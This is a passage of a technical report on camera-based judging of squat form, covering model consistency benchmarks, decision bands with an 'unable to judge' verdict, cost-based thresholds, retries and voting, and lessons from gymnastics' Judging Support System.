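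The camera may not be the only cause. Specialists rated 18.6% of the Nikon pictures inadequate, compared with 8.8% of the Canon pictures, mostly because of what was in the frame. The pictures also weren't paired images of the same eyes, so differences between patients could have contributed.

Tang concludes that neither higher resolution nor a different classifier consistently removes the difference between cameras, but for some tasks the choice of classifier mattered a great deal. In grading the severity of diabetic retinopathy, the classifier that did best on Canon pictures scored 0.692 on those and 0.527 on Nikon pictures, using a version of kappa that penalises large mistakes more. Another classifier, using the same features at the same resolution, scored 0.635 on the Canon and 0.705 on the Nikon. A developer who compared the two using only Canon pictures would have picked the one that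 did worse on the Nikon.

General-purpose models have improved quickly, but they are still less consistent than their average accuracy suggests. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, more than half of which included a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The researchers measured how often a model was right on a single try, and how often it would answer all four variants correctly four times each:

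| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Stronger models were much more consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra tends to fail on the same questions every time, so it gets all 16 answers right more than the roughly 70% of the time we would expect if its errors were independent. Running the same squat video through such a model again would therefore reveal few of its mistakes.

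Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high reasoning effort, its score for getting all 16 answers right rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

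This test is only indirect evidence about cameras, because its variants changed details of the question or picture, whereas filming one squat with two phones changes only the recording. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. People made mistakes too, answering 90.8% of the original questions in the final groups correctly.

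Recent general-purpose models were only modestly better than guessing at judging exercise form, as described earlier. A new model may well improve on that, but even with a higher average score it could make different mistakes on different phones. The developer should therefore test it on the same paired recordings as the old model before switching.

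## Setting thresholds, retries and human review

Cameras will still disagree about some squats, however carefully a developer places and calibrates them and trains the classifier. An app that has to accept or reject every squat will therefore get some of them wrong. A third verdict, "unable to judge", lets it decide the clear cases and pass the others to a person or a better camera.

### Three verdicts

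The app should reject a squat only when the person failed the standard. If the recording can't show whether they met it, telling them to squat deeper is bad advice, so the app should check that the recording is usable before it evaluates the angle.

Suppose the standard is a knee angle of 100 degrees or less, and the app makes no decision on readings between 92 and 108:

| Does the recording show the joints? | Reading | Verdict | Message to the user |
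|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Unable to judge | Move the phone to your side |
| Yes | 92° or less | Accept | Squat counted |
| Yes | Between 92° and 108° | Unable to judge | Too close to call |
| Yes | 108° or more | Reject | Not deep enough |

The two reasons for "unable to judge" need different messages, because moving the phone can bring a hidden ankle into view but won't make it easier to judge a squat that really is close to 100 degrees.

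Many standards have more than one requirement. If the app checks both squat depth and whether the knees cave inward, it should reject a squat that clearly fails either requirement and accept a squat only if it clearly meets both. The app can then reject a shallow squat from a side view alone, but it can't accept a deep one from that view, because it doesn't show whether the knees cave inward.

The margin model from the beginning of this report shows what the band between 92 and 108 degrees achieves. Suppose readings of the same squat vary between cameras with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the errors are independent:

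| True knee angle | Accept | Reject | Unable to judge | Opposite verdicts from two cameras | Opposite verdicts without the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85° | 92% | Almost 0 | 8% | Almost 0 | 0.3% |
| 90° | 66% | Almost 0 | 34% | Almost 0 | 4% |
| 95° | 27% | 0.5% | 72% | 0.3% | 27% |
| 100° | 5.5% | 5.5% | 89% | 0.6% | 50% |

For a squat at exactly 100 degrees, the band reduces opposite verdicts from 50% to 0.6% but leaves 89% of readings undecided. The undecided share is smaller across a normal mix of squats. If knee angles are spread evenly from 70 to 130 degrees, the app can't judge 27% of squats, and opposite verdicts fall from about 9% to 0.1%.

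Some disagreement moves to the edges of the band. At a true angle of 92 degrees, half of the readings result in "accept" and nearly all the others in "unable to judge", so two phones still give different verdicts about half the time. This is less serious than one phone accepting and the other rejecting, provided that "unable to judge" leads to a proper review. If the app treats it as a rejection, the band only makes the standard stricter.

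The band protects against scatter but not against bias. A squat at 104 degrees is too shallow to pass, and an unbiased camera accepts it 0.8% of the time. A camera that reads 8 degrees too low accepts it 21% of the time, so the developer should correct each camera's bias before setting the band.

### Letting the costs set the band

The right width depends on what each mistake costs. Let A be the cost of a false acceptance, R the cost of a false rejection and U the cost of making no decision, such as a few minutes of a reviewer's time. If q is the probability that a squat with a given reading met the standard, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − q)A and rejecting it has an expected cost of qR. When mistakes are expensive enough for a band to be worthwhile, the app should

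accept when q > 1 − U/A, and reject when q < U/R

If all depths near the threshold are equally common, q is Φ((100 − reading)/5). At a reading of 92 degrees, q is 94.5%. A band from 92 to 108 therefore makes sense if either mistake costs about 18 times as much as making no decision. Other costs lead to other limits:

| Cost of false acceptance (in units of U) | Cost of false rejection (in units of U) | Accept up to | Reject from |
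|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 92° | 108° |
| 100 | 10 | 88° | 106° |
| 10 | 100 | 94° | 112° |
| 2 | 2 | 100° | Just above 100° |

The second row might suit a fitness test for a dangerous job. The third might suit a rehabilitation app, if a false rejection could lead a patient to bend an injured knee too far. The last row has no band, which is reasonable for a workout diary whose users prefer an occasional wrong count to constant interruptions.

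The real value of q also depends on who uses the app. If nearly everyone squats deeply, a reading of 100 degrees is more likely to come from a deep squat that the camera misread, so both limits should move up. A developer can check this by counting how many labelled test squats with readings near 92 degrees met the standard.

### Retries and votes

Allowing several tries changes the error rates, even if the app stays the same. Suppose each try has a 5% chance of false acceptance when the squat falls short and a 10% chance of false rejection when it meets the standard. If the errors are independent, these are the results after three tries:

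| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 5% | 10% |
| Pass on any of three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Pass on all three | 0.01% | 27.1% |
| Pass on at least two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |

The first figure for "any of three" is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and it rises to 40% with ten tries. The same arithmetic applies if you combine the verdicts of three cameras filming one squat. A majority vote reduces both kinds of error, while each of the other two rules reduces one and increases the other.

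Voting helps less when the cameras make the same mistakes. If all three share a single result half the time and err independently otherwise, a majority vote produces 6.4% false rejections instead of 2.8%. Shared errors also limit how much averaging the angles helps. Suppose the 5-degree standard deviation combines a shared error of 4 degrees, perhaps from baggy trousers, with an independent error of 3. Averaging three cameras reduces the standard deviation only to 4.4 degrees, and adding more cameras can't bring it below 4.

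Letting people choose their camera increases false acceptance even more than letting them retry. Suppose three phones wrongly accept 1%, 4% and 10% of shallow squats. Someone who finds the phone with the 10% rate and uses it every time has a 27% chance of getting a shallow squat accepted within three tries. Users can also look for a camera position that makes the knee look more bent, such as a high shelf. To prevent this, the app should fix the camera position before it shows any angle.

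Retries can undo the benefit of the third verdict. Suppose a person always squats to exactly 100 degrees and keeps repeating the squat until the app accepts or rejects one. This takes about nine tries on average, and the app is equally likely to end by accepting or rejecting. Two phones used this way would again disagree 50% of the time.

A sensible policy is to let users retry freely when the recording fails the set-up check, but to have a reviewer or a more accurate camera check squats inside the band. If the app allows retries after a rejection, the developer should set the number of retries in advance and measure the error rates of the whole procedure, not of a single try. The second squat can also be better than the first, so whether it should count depends on the app's purpose. Rewarding the improvement may make sense in training, while a test may have to be scored on the first attempt.

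### Gymnastics' Judging Support System

Artistic gymnastics has the best-documented example of using many fixed cameras to help people reach a verdict. The technology company Fujitsu and the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG), now called World Gymnastics, have been developing the Judging Support System since 2017. Government Technology's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing Gymnastics Judging* (2024) explains that four to eight cameras film each apparatus. The software combines their images into a three-dimensional model of the gymnast's body, then compares its joint positions with the official definition of each skill.

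Fixed cameras prevent users from putting a phone in the wrong place, though a coach can still block the view. According to Fujitsu, the system could recognise about 2,000 elements and agreed with human identifications about 90% of the time. If its disagreements were independent, it would match a human on every element of a ten-element routine about 35% of the time. That is a good reason to use it to assist human judges, although the 90% figure doesn't show whether the software or the human was right when they disagreed.

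At the 2023 World Championships, officials could consult the system after an inquiry, in which a gymnast challenges the difficulty score (the part based on the elements performed), or when the scoring system blocked a score because the judges and a supervisor disagreed too much. After an inquiry, a review with the system raised Croatian gymnast Tin Srbić's high bar score by 0.2 points, enough for a silver medal and a place at the Olympics. Another review raised Australian Clay Mason Stephens's pommel horse score by more than three points because the judges had failed to count some of his elements.

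The system now has a larger role. FIG's *Appendix to the Codes of Points* (2026) makes it available to judges and supervisors before they enter their difficulty scores. World Gymnastics' *Judging Support System (JSS)* lists a 2025 trial in which supervisors used it on two apparatus, and a plan for them to use it on all ten at the World Championships in Rotterdam in October 2026. It also states that the system makes no official decisions.

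The limits for blocking a difficulty score are a practical example of a band with unequal costs. They depend on how far the judges' score is from the supervisor's:

| Stage of competition | Blocked if the judges are lower by | Blocked if the judges are higher by |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | 0.50 or more | 0.30 or more |
| Team, all-around and mixed team finals | 0.50 or more | 0.20 or more |
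| Apparatus finals | 0.50 or more | 0.10 or more |

The rules are stricter about scores that are too high, especially in finals. One likely reason is that a federation can file inquiries only for its own gymnasts, so it has reason to challenge scores that are too low but not scores that are too high.

When a score is blocked, the president of the Superior Jury (the panel that oversees the judging) and one or two supervisors who had no part in the original score review the video. Supervisors must enter their own score before they can see the judges' scores. This keeps the two scores separate, but wider use of the system makes them less so. If the software misidentifies an element and both the judges and the supervisor rely on it, their scores will match and nothing will trigger a review. FIG hopes the system will reduce the number of blocked scores, but a reduction wouldn't by itself show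 that the scores had become more accurate.

The system's use in Rotterdam drew criticism. Gymnastics coach Rick McCharles, in *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary* (2026), supports the project but points out that the software can't analyse curved body lines. He assumes that this led to stricter judging of straight and folded positions, including in skills that had received full credit only weeks earlier. In *A Cautionary Look at the Fujitsu Judging Support System* (2026), he reports that Hardy Fink, a veteran judge who was in Rotterdam, has sent the federation a long list of concerns and suggested improvements.

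McCharles offers no comparison of scores, so his explanation remains a suspicion. The federation could test it by having two groups of judges score the same recorded routines, one with the system's output and one without. Even if the stricter decisions were more accurate, gymnasts could reasonably complain that the standard had changed in practice without warning.

### What to record

The Government Technology article reports that even senior judges couldn't say how often officials had used the system at the 2023 championships, because nobody had recorded it. Srbić didn't know whether the system had helped decide his inquiry. The 2026 rules require the president of the Superior Jury to record every intervention and score change, but they don't mention consultations that leave the score unchanged.

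An app should save the software version, the phone model, the reading, the limits it applied, the verdict and the reason for any "unable to judge". It should also save every earlier attempt, because an acceptance on the tenth attempt is weaker evidence than one on the first. When a person reviews the squat, the log should include their verdict before and after seeing the app's, to show how often the app's verdict changes theirs.

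The video matters most in an appeal, because a reviewer can't tell from stored keypoints that the software put the knee in the wrong place. But people may not want a company to keep videos of them exercising at home. A reasonable compromise is to ask for consent, keep the video until the deadline for appeals and then delete it.

### Handling an appeal

People can't challenge a decision effectively if they don't know the reason for it. At the 2024 Paris Olympics, Romanian gymnast Sabrina Maneca-Voinea lost 0.1 points for allegedly stepping out of bounds. According to an award by the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), her side argued that it didn't challenge the penalty at the time partly because nobody had told her about the fault. The app should therefore show a rejected user the requirement, the reading and the picture it based its decision on.

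Under FIG's *2026 Technical Regulations* (2026), a team with access to the electronic system has two minutes to file an inquiry after the score appears. The first inquiry costs 300 Swiss francs, the second 500 and each later one 1,000, but the federation waives the fee if the difficulty score goes up. The review uses only official footage, can raise or lower the score, and is final. The fees and the risk of a lower score discourage teams from using an inquiry as a retry. A rehabilitation app doesn't have to keep a competition on schedule, so it can allow more time and has little reason to charge.

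An appeal needs a human reviewer who had no part in the original decision and who judges the squat before seeing the app's verdict. If the camera angle caused the problem, the reviewer needs footage from another camera, because a person can't see a hidden ankle either. If no such footage exists, the fair outcome is "unable to judge" and a new attempt with a better set-up.

When an appeal succeeds, everything that depended on the original verdict also has to be corrected. At a competition in Stuttgart in March 2026, the organisers left a score change out of the all-around total and named the wrong champion, as EssentiallySports reports. Japan's Ojima Nao received the title after they corrected the total. If an appeal reveals a software fault, the developer should look for other users whose verdicts it affected, including those who didn't complain.

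Appeals mainly reveal false rejections, because few people complain when an app wrongly accepts their squat. To find false acceptances, the developer also has to review a random sample of accepted squats. World Gymnastics' *54th Artistic Gymnastics World Championships Directives* (2026) scheduled video reviews of the finals in Rotterdam regardless of complaints, followed by closing meetings with Fujitsu.

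### When an update calls for a new test

A test result applies to the phones and software that the developer tested. Stored recordings are enough to check some changes, but not those that affect how the camera takes the picture:

| Change | Rerun stored recordings? | Film new paired recordings? |
|---|---|---|
| New pose estimator or classifier | Yes | Yes, if verdicts or angles change noticeably |
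| New app version that changes camera settings | Yes | Yes |
| Operating system update | Yes | Yes, at least a small set |
| New phone model | Yes | Yes |
| New threshold or band | Recalculate from stored readings | No, if the readings cover the new limits |
| New exercise or a different group of users | No | Yes |

Phones often update automatically, so the app should compare the phone's model and system version with a list of tested combinations each time it starts. A change in procedure also requires a test, even if the software stays the same. For example, if judges start consulting a system before scoring instead of only after a dispute, its mistakes can affect many more scores.

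The new test should measure scatter as well as average error. If an update increases the standard deviation from 5 to 7 degrees, the band from 92 to 108 lets through opposite verdicts on 3.2% of squats at exactly 100 degrees, up from 0.6%. Widening the band to about 89 to 111 would bring the rate back to about 0.6%. Until the developer has tested a new phone, the app can use a wider band on it or send its borderline squats to a reviewer.
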